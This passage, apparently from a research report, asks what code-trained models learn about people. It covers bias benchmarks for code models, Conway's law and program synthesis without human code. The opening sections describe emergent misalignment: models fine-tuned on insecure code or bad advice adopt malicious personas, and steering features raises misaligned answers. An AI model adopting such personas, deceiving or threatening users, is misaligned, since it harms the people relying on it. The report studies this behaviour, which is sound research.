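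Other evidence also suggests that models draw conclusions about the character behind an answer. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions later work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on outdated bird taxonomy unexpectedly shifted the identity that a model adopted. Old bird names suggest when a writer lived, even though they are neither harmful nor careless, and a model trained on old books could pick up on that.

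The same paper cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training on one narrow kind of data is an unrealistic stand-in for a model's full training. Public code contains plenty of insecure programs, but a model usually sees them mixed with secure programs, documentation and other data, so the examples as a whole don't suggest a single character. Betley and colleagues' results show what a model can infer from code when nearly all the examples suggest the same character, and ordinary training on repositories might not have the same effect.

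### Where the character came from

Researchers disagree about what the fine-tuning changes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that it erodes the safety training that made the model a well-behaved assistant. If so, the model may not learn anything about character from insecure code, and its bad behaviour is what remains when the earlier training wears off. Another explanation is that the fine-tuning strengthens a particular persona, a set of character traits that the model had already learned to imitate. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* notes that the two can look the same in a model's behaviour, although researchers can tell them apart by examining its internal activity.

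Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four general models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared their internal activity with that of versions trained on good advice. They used a tool that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. Training on the harmful advice strengthened features connected with manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, and weakened features connected with refusing requests and being an assistant. These results provide some evidence for both explanations.

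The researchers then changed individual features directly. Strengthening one feature in a well-behaved version of Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its responses misaligned. The highest rate from fine-tuning in any of the four models was 35%. Strengthening randomly chosen features in three of the models almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. Weakening one of the harmful features in another Google model, which had become misaligned through fine-tuning, cut its rate of misaligned responses to about 1%. This is good evidence that the personas help cause the behaviour, at least after training on bad advice.

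*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites work by Soligo and colleagues showing that a model can adopt a broad persona more easily than it can learn a narrow rule to be harmful only when it writes code or gives medical advice. This is another possible explanation for why the change spreads so widely. It fits the persona explanation, since a model that already has a general way to act maliciously has less to learn.

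Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features, to see what sort of text the features might have come from. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. They used these documents in place of the models' training data, which is not public, so the search can't prove that the models learned the personas from such stories. But it suggests that the personas have more to do with ordinary human writing than with code.

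Fine-tuning a model on documents about villains didn't reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same material did. The question-and-answer format may matter because it puts the model in the position of the person giving the harmful answer. The AI's phrasing may also have contributed.

These findings may not fully explain the effect of insecure code, because Vetter and colleagues trained their models on harmful advice in ordinary language. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that several sets of bad advice were similar to one another but generally unlike the insecure-code data. The same personas could still be involved in both cases, but showing this would require evidence from models trained on insecure code.

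Even so, Betley and colleagues' result involves more than an author variable such as skill. After training on insecure code, the models produced views and advice on unrelated subjects that a person with bad intentions might give. This is at least a crude model of minds, because it applies outside code. But the models had already been trained on a vast amount of human prose before the insecure code. The experiments therefore show that code can activate an existing idea of a malicious character, but they don't show that a model could form that idea from code alone.

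A code-only model would have less evidence about people, but repositories contain malicious programs, angry discussions and warnings about attackers, so it could learn that some people write harmful code on purpose. To test how much it learns, researchers could fine-tune StarCoderBase on insecure code and have it continue ordinary issue threads. If it only introduced more security holes, it might have learned only a style of programming. If it also began to deceive or threaten the other participants, that would suggest it had formed some idea of a hostile person from repositories alone.

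## Whether code-trained models learn about users and social groups

Code also contains information about the people who will use it. A programmer has to decide what to ask those people, what to let them do and what to tell them when something goes wrong. Suppose the shop starts selling online, and its programmer writes a routine that opens an account for a new customer:

```
def sign_up(title, first_name, last_name, birth_year, email, country="US"):
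    if title not in ["Mr", "Mrs", "Miss"]:
        return "Please choose a title."
    if len(last_name) < 2:
        return "Please enter your real last name."
    if 2026 - birth_year < 13:
        return "Please ask a parent to sign up for you."
    if email in accounts:
        return "Welcome back! Have you forgotten your password?"
    accounts[email] = [title, first_name, last_name, country, "customer"]
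    return "Thanks, " + first_name + "!"
```

The programmer made at least eight assumptions about customers in these few lines:

| Part of the routine | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Two boxes for names | Everyone has a first name and a last name |
| The check on length | Nobody's last name is a single letter, though some Korean families spell theirs "O" |
| The three titles | A woman's title depends on whether she is married, and a man's doesn't |
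| The age check | Children under 13 need a parent's help and have a parent to ask |
| One account per address | People don't share email addresses |
| The question about passwords | Someone who signs up twice has probably forgotten a password |
| `country="US"` | Most customers are American |
| `"customer"` | New arrivals shouldn't have the same powers as staff |

Some of the assumptions programmers make about users in their code are sensible and others are mistaken. A model trained on many routines containing these assumptions could learn programmers' beliefs about users, which aren't always accurate.

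The titles, the age limit and the messages are part of what the routine does, like the 40 in the payroll function, so renaming the variables wouldn't remove them. Much other software also reflects views about people, such as who should see a patient's test results (the permissions in a hospital's records system) or what people want to watch next (a film site's recommendation rules). Programmers also invent users to test their software with. If the shop's test customers are all married Americans in their thirties, the programmer probably had customers like that in mind.

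Code contains these traces of people, but finding out what models have learned about people requires testing the models. A model could learn that 13 and 18 often follow `age <` without connecting either number with children.

### A code-only model on sentences about people

Li and colleagues ran such a test on StarCoderBase, the code-only model from BigCode. They used StereoSet, a collection of sentences, each with a gap and three ways to fill it. In a sentence about a housekeeper's nationality, "Mexican" fits a stereotype, "Italian" goes against it, and "computer" makes no sense.

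StereoSet produces three scores. The language-model score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful word to the senseless one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotypical word to the one that goes against the stereotype, so 50 is neutral. The third score, called ICAT, combines them. If l is the language-model score and s is the stereotype score,

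ICAT = l × min(s, 100 − s) / 50.

A model that always chose meaningful words and had no overall preference for stereotypes would score 100. Li and colleagues compared StarCoderBase with two general models, Meta's LLaMA-13B and Salesforce's CodeGen. CodeGen is built for programming, but *A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) reports that it was trained on both code and The Pile, a large collection of mostly ordinary text.

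| Model | Language-model score | Stereotype score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 87.6 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| CodeGen-16B-Multi | 87.3 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| StarCoderBase | 86.2 | 55.5 | 76.7 |

A model trained on code repositories handled sentences about people almost as well as LLaMA, a text model, did. It also showed weaker stereotypes, with scores closer to neutral than LLaMA's for gender, profession, race and religion.

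A high language-model score doesn't require much knowledge of people, though. Anyone who knows that a housekeeper isn't a computer can get that item right. The stereotype score is more informative, because preferring "Mexican" to "Italian" depends on an association between a job and a nationality. StarCoderBase scored 5.5 points above neutral and LLaMA 13.4, so StarCoderBase had apparently picked up some of these associations, but fewer or weaker ones than LLaMA.

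A neutral score would be ambiguous, because StereoSet can't distinguish a fair model from one that has learned nothing about the group. A model trained on no text about Mexicans would have no basis for preferring either nationality, and neither would one trained on the stereotype and an equal amount of text contradicting it. Both models would satisfy someone worried about discrimination, but only the first would satisfy someone who wants a human-free domain.

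The gap between the models looks smaller on other tests. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares pairs of nearly identical sentences, StarCoder's overall stereotype score was 61.9, against 67.8 for LLaMA and 59.1 for CodeGen. StarCoder was close to neutral on gender, at 50.8. On disability it scored 81.7, the same as LLaMA, although that category has only 60 pairs.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) tests which pronouns models expect for people in different professions. On the test's scale, the bias towards male pronouns was 0.55 for the largest StarCoderBase model and 0.36 for CodeLlama-13B, a general model. The StereoSet results on gender suggested the opposite.

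In the same paper, models completed sentences about various groups, and a classifier rated how negative the results were. The code-only model, the 7-billion-parameter StarCoderBase, averaged 0.33 for political ideologies and 0.04 for gender. CodeLlama, a more general model of the same size, averaged 0.30 and 0.05. Sentences about political ideologies probably invite criticism from any writer, but StarCoderBase had learned to treat the two topics differently, to about the same degree as CodeLlama.

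### Toxic text, general knowledge and conversation

Li and colleagues also gave the models 10,000 sentence openings that tend to draw offensive text from language models. A classifier flagged 0.42% of StarCoderBase's continuations as toxic, 0.74% of LLaMA's and 0.21% of CodeGen's. Checking against a list of offensive words gave higher rates but the same order. The least toxic of the three was a general model, so training on repositories can't be the only way to get polite output. Politeness is also weak evidence of how much a model knows about people, since a tactful person may know a great deal.

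Tests of general knowledge are more relevant. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including humanities and social sciences, StarCoderBase got 34.2% right, where guessing would get 25%. GPT-NeoX, a larger model trained on general text, got 32.9%, and LLaMA-13B, the best text model in the comparison, got 46.9%. StarCoderBase had evidently learned something about the world outside programming, but much less than LLaMA-13B.

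Surprisingly, StarCoder could act as a conversational assistant. Developers usually get this behaviour through instruction training, which shows a model many examples of requests being followed. Li and colleagues instead used a long prompt from Anthropic and added sample conversations about programming. The prompt described an assistant that tries to be helpful, polite and "emotionally aware", and showed it talking to people. StarCoder then answered new questions and followed instructions, though not always exactly. When asked for a function that gives today's date, it agreed cheerfully but wrote a three-line script that prints the date. Li and colleagues called it "capable yet brittle" because it sometimes proposed wrong solutions, got facts wrong or made offensive comments.

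The sample conversations gave StarCoder a lot to imitate, so the result doesn't show that it understood what a user wanted. But StarCoderBase could also act as a helper without such examples. Li and colleagues gave it the start of an issue thread in which someone had run out of memory while training a text classifier. The model replied as a second participant. It greeted the first, explained that the software wasn't at fault, and suggested freeing some memory or processing less data at a time. It had learned this pattern from the way people answer each other on GitHub.

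That example also points to the main difficulty in interpreting these results, which is that StarCoderBase could have learned its stereotypes and manners from natural language, and nothing about social groups from the programs themselves. Its training data included issue threads, documentation and web pages, and about a fifth of it was natural language. Every test described so far also used English prose.

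### Models trained on source files alone

Nobody appears to have tested what a model trained only on source files learns about social groups. Such a test, preferably with comments removed from the files, would be the obvious way to settle the question.

Models suitable for testing this exist. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) introduced PolyCoder, a model trained only on code in 12 programming languages. Microsoft's CodeGPT came in two versions, one trained from scratch and the other adapted from GPT-2, a model of ordinary English. Comparing those two would be a good start because they have the same design.

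Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024) removed comments for a different purpose, to study logical inference. In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?*, they trained small models from scratch on modified Python and tested them on logic puzzles written in English. A model trained on ordinary Python got 34% of one set right, and one trained on Python without comments got 23%. When the researchers also replaced the names in the code with random strings, the model got none right.

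Even the 34% was close to chance, so these models weren't good at logic. Uchiyama and colleagues think the last model failed because it had lost its natural language ability and could no longer follow the examples in the prompt. The same would happen with StereoSet, because a model that can't process the word "housekeeper" would show no stereotypes, whatever it had learned from sign-up forms and age checks.

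One way around this is to teach the model vocabulary afterwards. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained a small network on Java with the comments removed, then froze most of it and trained only new word representations on Spanish text. The network trained first on Java reached a perplexity of 139 on Spanish, compared with 493 for one trained first on random words. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, so lower is better.

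But a network first trained on nested pairs of matching symbols, like brackets inside brackets, reached 171. Those symbols contain no information about society, so most of Java's advantage probably came from its structure. This is another reason to interpret StarCoderBase's language-model score cautiously. The method would also be a poor test of social knowledge, because the Spanish text itself contains information about people.

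In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) mixed code and web text in different proportions and found that a higher share of code could harm performance on tasks that measure real-world knowledge. This fits the idea that models learn less about people from code than from web text. However, they left the comments in the code and suggested removing them in future work.

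A better test of a source-only model would be written entirely in code. Researchers could show the model an unfinished set of test customers, including a nurse and an engineer, and compare the probabilities it gave to "male" and "female" for each. They could then retrain the model on files without comments, and again with random names, to see which part of the code the associations came from.

### Functions that judge people

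Several studies have used code to look for bias, though mostly in general models. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let p be a protected attribute, such as someone's religion, and let n be everything else a function takes into account. The function f is biased if

f(n, p) ≠ f(n, p′)

for two values p and p′, when the attribute shouldn't affect the outcome. The condition at the end matters. The shop's sign-up routine treats a 12-year-old and a 30-year-old differently, but most people would think it should. Python's rules determine whether the two results differ, and people have to decide whether the difference is justified.

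OpenAI's researchers looked for bias in Codex by giving it only the first line of a function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that Codex often continued `def gender(x):` as if there were only two genders. For `def race(x):`, most of its functions included "White", and many added only a few other categories and then "other". In a few cases, after helping to classify people by age, Codex suggested classifying them by emotion.

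The researchers think Codex learned such categories partly from software that processes data about people. This seems likely, because a program that reads a survey has to list the possible answers. Social categories can enter a model this way through code itself, without any comments or discussion.

Prejudice in Codex's comments probably came from the ordinary text used to train GPT-3, the general model Codex was built from, rather than from Codex's GitHub training data. When researchers prompted Codex to write about religions, "terrorist" and "violent" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions, as they did with GPT-3. The researchers then examined the comments in the GitHub data and found that negative and profane words were not especially common near words for race, gender or religion.

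Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, gave models a more leading prompt. It contained two harmless functions, for finding bad cars and delicious apples, followed by the first line of a third, such as `find_sick_people(people, ethnicity)`. They varied the adjective and the attribute to make 392 prompts and collected ten answers to each. They counted an answer as biased if it named a real group, for example by selecting everyone whose ethnicity was "asian".

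| Model | Learned from | Answers naming a group | Programming problems solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder 1.3B | Code and Stack Overflow | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| InCoder 6.7B | Code and Stack Overflow | 32.6% | 15.2% |
| CodeGen 350M | General text and code | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| CodeGen 2.7B | General text and code | 45.2% | 23.7% |
| CodeGen 6.1B | General text and code | 62.7% | 26.1% |
| Codex | General text and code | 82.6% | 47.0% |

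Liu and colleagues conclude that all these models have severe social biases and that larger models have more. The figures also fit a less dramatic explanation, that the models are following the pattern in the prompt. The example functions compare an attribute with a specific value, so a model that follows the pattern has to name a specific ethnicity or religion, and models that are better at programming follow it more reliably. Codex named a group about as often for flattering adjectives (82.4%) as for randomly chosen unflattering ones (81.9%). InCoder and CodeGen never named one when the prompt had no example functions.

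Which groups the models chose would be better evidence of prejudice, and here the results were mixed. For InCoder 6.7B, the researchers compared how often white and Black people were the target, on a scale from −1 (only Black people) to 1 (only white people). The score was −0.24 for one list of negative adjectives, 0.66 for another, and 0.44 for positive ones. (Liu and colleagues describe the first of these the other way round, which doesn't fit their own formula.)

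Even if the study is weak evidence about prejudice, it shows that the models had learned which words name a religion or an ethnicity. InCoder is the most relevant because it is the closest to a code-only model. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) lists InCoder's training data as 159 gigabytes of public code and 57 gigabytes of questions, answers and comments from Stack Overflow. InCoder was not trained on a broad collection of web text, yet it could fill in "Hispanic" as an ethnicity. It is unclear whether it learned this from code or from Stack Overflow.

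### Hiring, admissions and medical treatment

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) used more realistic tasks in *FairCoder*. They showed a model a function that scores a candidate on relevant qualities, then asked it to write a similar one for a particular job, university subject or medical treatment. The available attributes included relevant ones and others such as gender, race, age or parents' income. A fair model could leave the others out, or use them without favouring any group.

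In a second task, the model received a function that rates a quality such as ambition or sympathy, and had to write test cases by inventing people who would score highly. The researchers counted the genders and races it gave these people.

Their main measure, FairScore, combines two numbers. R is the proportion of answers that leave out the sensitive attributes. E is the entropy of the model's preferences among groups in the remaining answers, scaled so that 1 means equal treatment and 0 means that one group gets everything. Then

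FairScore = R + E − R × E.

Suppose a model ignores gender in 60% of its functions and, in the rest, gives men 90% of the points awarded for gender. E is then about 0.47, and the FairScore is 0.6 + 0.47 − 0.28 = 0.79. This score is fairly high even though the model strongly favours men whenever it considers gender, so a high FairScore doesn't show that a model lacks stereotypes.

Du and colleagues tested eleven models, all of them general. Three pairs are useful because one model in each pair came from further training the other on code:

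| Model | FairScore, functions | FairScore, test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Extra training on code had no consistent effect. Both CodeLlama models did worse than Llama 2 on functions, but Qwen's coding model did better than the original Qwen model on both tasks. Their developers had also trained these models to follow instructions, and differences in that training could explain much of the variation.

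The functions' content reveals more than the scores. In college admissions, every model gave extra points to applicants whose parents had advanced degrees, and most favoured rich families. In hiring, most favoured younger candidates. The GPT models gave women extra points for jobs that men dominate, and their output gave promoting diversity as the reason. When asked for a high-risk HIV case, models often made the patient a Black man. A model must have learned about people to do these things, but these models were also trained on ordinary prose about universities, careers and illness, and could have learned it there.

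Stereotypes also differ from facts about the world, so *Mitigating Gender Bias in Code Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2024) gives each of 320 professions two scores, one for its actual gender balance and one for the balance people assume. Lifeguards, for example, are fairly evenly divided between men and women, but people tend to picture a man. A model whose code followed the first score would have learned about the workforce, while one whose code followed the second would have learned about people's beliefs. Learning those beliefs would be more useful for predicting what a human reviewer expects to see.

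A model's response can also depend on who is asking for code. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) found that the wording of real requests differs slightly by gender, though differences in experience may account for much of this. It found little evidence that gender affected whether the resulting code worked. Models did show gender bias when reviewing code, but its size and direction varied by model. Models that can discuss code have usually been trained on a lot of prose, so this result doesn't show that they learned the bias from code.

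### Conway's law

Software may also contain information about the organisation that built it. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, a claim that became known as Conway's law. In one of his examples, a research organisation assigned five people to one compiler and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

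The reasoning is that two parts of a program can work closely together only if the people who write them agree on the details. Suppose one contractor writes the shop's payroll program and another writes its staff rota program. If the contractors rarely speak, the payroll program might read a file of hours that the rota program saves every Friday. A single programmer might have let the two programs share data directly.

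Researchers call the general version of this idea the mirroring hypothesis. Alan MacCormack, Carliss Baldwin and John Rusnak tested it in 2012 by comparing companies' programs with open-source programs that did similar jobs. Open-source contributors are usually scattered and loosely organised, so the hypothesis predicts that the parts of their programs will depend less on one another. This was true in every pair, and a change to one part could spread up to eight times as far in the company's program as in the open-source one.

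In 2016 Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed 142 studies, from software and other industries, of the mirroring hypothesis, which holds that a product's structure matches the structure of the organization that builds it. Most studies of companies supported the hypothesis, but open collaborative projects often departed from it. Their contributors could work on closely connected parts without belonging to the same team, partly because they could all see the shared code. Conway's law is therefore weaker for open collaborative software, which makes up much of the code in public training data.

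No one seems to have tested whether a language model can recover an organisation's structure from its code. Doing so from the program text alone would be difficult. The Friday file might exist because the contractors didn't talk, because the rota program was old, or because the shop wanted payroll to keep working when the rota program failed. A model would have to see many files together to notice such divisions, and would need other evidence to choose between the explanations. Commit histories could provide that evidence, because they show who changes which parts and who changes them together.

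A fair test would use projects whose teams are known but not mentioned in the repository, and ask a code-only model which files were written by the same team. Success would matter for audits, because mistakes often survive where two teams' code meets and each team assumes the other has checked it.

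## How program-synthesis tasks are generated without human code

A developer who worries about what public code reveals could have a computer write the training programs instead. Program synthesis, which means automatically finding a program that meets a specification, suits this well because the specification doesn't have to be in English. It can be a handful of inputs, each with the output the program should give. A task generator, a program that produces training tasks automatically, can then make as many tasks as anyone wants from random numbers. (Many datasets described as synthetic come from language models instead, and those can pass on what the models learned from people.)

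### One task from start to finish

Researchers define a domain-specific language, a small programming language built for one family of tasks. A generator then draws a random program in that language, discards it if it is trivial, and otherwise runs it on random inputs and records the outputs. A model receives only the inputs and outputs and must recover the program or another that does the same thing.

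Suppose a language has five operations on lists of numbers: `sort`, `reverse`, `double`, `add1`, and `drop`, which removes the first number. There are 25 programs with two operations, and 22 remain after removing three trivial ones. The program `reverse, reverse` does nothing, and both `sort, sort` and `reverse, sort` do the same as `sort` alone.

The generator picks `sort, drop` and runs it on two random lists:

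| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 5, 2, 0 | 2, 5 |

A model can solve the task by elimination. Each output is one number shorter than its input, so the program must use `drop` exactly once. The outputs contain only numbers from the inputs, which makes `double` and `add1` unlikely. Four candidates remain, with `drop` before or after `sort` or `reverse`. On the first list, both `sort, drop` and `drop, sort` give 3, 4, because the list is already in order. On the second list, `drop, sort` gives 0, 2, which is wrong, so the answer is `sort, drop`.

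A network that practises on many such tasks can learn these clues, for instance that a shorter output suggests `drop`. Nobody has to write the training programs or judge the answers, since a computer can generate the programs and check any proposed answer by running it. People still choose the operations and how the generator samples them.

### DeepCoder

The best-known early system of this kind is *DeepCoder* (2016). Balog, Gaunt and colleagues built its language from 34 functions for handling whole numbers and lists of them. One of their example programs keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the order. For a list whose negative numbers are −17, −3, −5, −9 and −8, the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68.

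The generator went through the possible programs and removed any that contained a step with no effect on the output or that had a shorter equivalent. For each remaining program, it worked backwards from the allowed range of outputs to find inputs that would keep the program's numbers within bounds, and it dropped the program if there were none.

The network was given five examples and estimated how likely each function was to appear in the program. In the example above, the outputs are all negative, all divisible by 4 and in descending order, and each of those properties suggests a particular function. An ordinary search program, not the network, then built the programs, trying combinations of the most likely functions first.

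The network's estimates made the search much faster. On three-step programs, one search method needed 861 milliseconds per task to solve 60% of the tasks when it relied only on how common each function was, and 27 milliseconds when it used the estimates. Another method sped up only about threefold. The network also helped with programs one step longer than any it had trained on.

The language could express a few of the simplest problems from programming contests. In one, a shopper wants to buy a painting for each of *k* friends as cheaply as possible. The program sorts the prices, takes the first *k* and adds them up. Someone would first have to turn the story into numbers, because the network would receive only the number of friends, 2, the prices 3, 5, 4, 7, 5, and the answer, 7. Balog and colleagues acknowledged that most contest problems were out of reach, partly because their language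 had no general loops.

### Habits of the sampler

Randomly generated programs are free of an author's habits but still reflect the biases of their generator. If the generator rarely nests loops, a model trained on its programs may never learn to nest them, and a test set from the same generator will hardly show the gap.

In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (2019), Shin, Kant and colleagues showed that a model trained on random programs can do much worse when its test inputs are generated differently. They used Karel, a teaching language with conditions and loops, whose programs steer a robot around a grid and have it pick up or put down markers. They rebuilt an existing model that had learned from random Karel programs, each with five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran. The model solved 73.5% of the standard test tasks, but only 27.9% when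 they kept the test programs the same and drew the grids with more even proportions of walls, markers and grid sizes.

Changing the programs lowered accuracy even more. The model solved 0.64% of tasks whose programs had one `while` loop inside another. It also did poorly on some very easy tasks, solving 16% of those whose program was a single action, such as one turn, compared with 73% for programs of eight actions. Every training program had at least two actions, including at least one move, so none consisted of a single turn.

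Shin and colleagues' solution was to sample more evenly. They chose a feature, such as the amount of nesting, and discarded some of the common cases. If a fraction P(x) of the generator's programs have the value x for that feature, they keep each such program with probability

min P / P(x),

where min P is the fraction for the rarest value. (They add a small constant above and below the line to save time.) If 80% of programs have no nested loops and 20% do, the generator keeps all the nested ones and a quarter of the others, and ends up with equal numbers.

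Retraining on more evenly sampled grids raised accuracy to between 57% and 80% on twelve unusual sets of tasks, including four on which the original model had scored below 3%. *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) automated the search for weaknesses by looking for the distribution of tasks on which a given model performs worst.

Sampling the grids evenly didn't make the models good at problems that people had written. Shin and colleagues collected 36 Karel exercises from an introductory Stanford course and a coding initiative for beginners. The original model solved 4 and the retrained one 7. Many of the exercises needed longer programs than the random ones, and they often came with a single example, whereas the models had been trained with five. When the researchers varied the number of examples during training, the models solved 12 and 11, respectively.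 Varying the number of examples to match how teachers set exercises therefore helped more than even sampling, but at least two thirds of the exercises remained unsolved.

### Can a model learn what commands do without human text?

A high score on tasks from a familiar generator might come from shallow patterns. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) therefore looked for more direct evidence that a model had learned a language's semantics. They generated 500,000 random Karel programs of six to ten commands, without conditions or loops, and ran each program on its own five random 8-by-8 grids. Each training text consisted of the five grids before and after each run, followed by the program.

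A language model with 350 million parameters was then trained from scratch to predict the next symbol in these texts. It never received human-written code or prose, or the states in between, such as where the robot was after the third command. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new tasks.

For the first half of training, the model mostly produced repetitive programs, and about 10% of its answers were right. At one stage it answered every task with nine commands to pick up a marker. Over the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. Nearly all the improvement came in the last quarter.

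Jin and Rinard fitted probes to the model's internal activity, as Karvonen did with the chess models, to test whether it tracked the robot. While the model was writing a program, a probe predicted which way the robot would be facing at that point, how far it had moved from its start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The most powerful probe scored an average of 82.3% across the three features.

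But the model might store only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe could have learned what those commands do. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, calculated where the robot would have gone under them, and trained new probes to read those positions from the same internal activity. If the model stored only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones.

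They tried two sets of new meanings. One swapped left and right turns. The other reassigned all five commands, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. The probes scored as follows:

| Type of probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

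Every probe did best with the real meanings, which suggests that the model encoded some information about the robot's actual position. The largest drops call for some caution, though, because two of the real commands only handle markers and change none of the three features, whereas every command in the fully reassigned version turns or moves the robot. That version may be harder for any probe to follow, regardless of what the model stores.

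Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but the drops are only 1.7 to 5.9 points. Small drops are expected even if the model tracks the robot, because the swapped path is nearly a mirror image of the real one and a probe can compute one from the other. The drops also tended to grow as the model got better at writing programs. Together, the results are good evidence that the model represented part of the program's state, but the more powerful probes probably computed much of the rest themselves.

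Jin and Rinard also report signs that the model represents states it has not reached yet, but the evidence for this is weaker. The best probe predicted the state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, while assuming the state would not change gave 75.6%. For one command ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe.

The model's success on new tasks is hard to explain unless it had learned what the commands do, at least for the kinds of tasks this generator produces. Some of the test programs were shorter than any in training, so it couldn't have memorized those. But a language without loops or variables is a very easy case.

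Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, used a richer language called MicroPy, which has conditions, procedures that can call themselves, and data that programs can change. In principle, it can express any computation. They trained a model with 59.5 million parameters to run programs rather than write them, using only random, meaningless programs. At each step, the model had to predict one small change, such as looking up the value of a variable or replacing an `if` with the branch that applies.

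There are only a few kinds of step, and one of the two generators was designed to produce rare situations, which addresses the problem that Shin and colleagues found. The researchers then tested the model on programs they wrote themselves, which copied and flipped bits, added and multiplied binary numbers, and solved small logic puzzles. The model predicted every symbol correctly, even in a run of 7,552 lines, although no training program had run for more than 128 lines.

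That result is less surprising than the figures make it seem. Software outside the model deleted each finished piece of work, so the model only had to process a limited amount of text at once, and a long run was mostly a series of familiar steps. The arithmetic tests used numbers of at most ten bits. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to execute human-written programs without training on any.

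### Random programs for a universal machine

A domain-specific language limits what a model can learn. Some researchers have removed that limit by sampling programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any computation. They usually aim to train a good general predictor rather than a model that writes programs.

The theory behind this is Solomonoff induction. Given a sequence x, it considers every program whose output begins with x and gives each a weight that depends on its length:

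M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Suppose a sequence begins 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and continues with 0, and the other is 13 bits long and continues with 1. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, so the shorter program counts eight times as much and the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. When every program is included, the method predicts any sequence a computer could produce very well, but no computer can carry it out in full.

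Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks to approximate Solomonoff induction, which predicts data by weighting all the programs that could have produced it. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, and also halves the probability of generating that program from random bits. A network that learns to predict the outputs of enough random programs should therefore come to predict as Solomonoff induction would. They used a language with seven instructions, ran each program for up to 1,000 steps, and trained the networks only on the outputs.

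Some of what the networks learned carried over to other artificial problems, and neither the original training nor these later problems involved human text. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, did somewhat better than chance at tasks such as reversing a string. LSTMs, an older type, transferred best to random sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones.

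A random program could in theory print the works of Shakespeare, but Grau-Moya and colleagues note that this is extremely unlikely. They see ordinary language models as having an advantage because their training data comes from people and therefore matches the tasks people care about. A developer who wants a human-free domain would use random programs because their output is unlikely to match those tasks.

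In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tested whether such training helps with real text. His generator started with random characters and passed them through an LSTM with random weights, then passed some of the results through another, and so on. Random characters contain nothing to learn, but each pass makes them partly predictable because the network's fixed calculations leave patterns in its output.

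After training on these strings alone, a transformer predicted text from Wikipedia, a German book and JavaScript code without comments better than a simple statistical method that used only the last few characters. Larger models did better. The model had never encountered German, but some patterns hold in almost any sequence. For instance, a character that is common at the start of a passage will probably be common later too. The model picked up each passage's specific patterns from the passage itself. It still failed at some very simple artificial tasks, such as repeating six random bits in reverse.

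Bloem then trained the model further on human data, either Wikipedia or the code of the Linux operating system. It reached a good level about a million training examples sooner than the same model trained from scratch, though both ended up at a similar level. That comparison leaves out the roughly 20 million random strings it had already trained on. Bloem thinks this earlier training could be worthwhile because one such model could be the starting point for many tasks. He also points out that, before the further training, the model is guaranteed to contain no sensitive data and no social biases learned from data.

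*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) replaced random sampling with a second network that learned which programs to write. One network proposes programs and the other predicts their output. The proposer is rewarded when a program would move the predictor further in the direction of its recent learning. This discourages pure noise, which is hard to predict but teaches nothing lasting.

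The proposer had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The predictors also learned to pick up new rules from examples. Given enough examples, they reversed strings almost perfectly, and they learned to add numbers. Their predictions of real text, code, images and speech improved steadily with more computing power, and much faster than with random sampling.

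Both networks started from random weights and never trained on natural data, but the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by checking performance on web text and DNA, so a very small amount of information about human writing may have reached the networks. A third approach, which trained models on strings from random grammars, did better than self-play on text and code. The nested structure of these strings resembles that of language.

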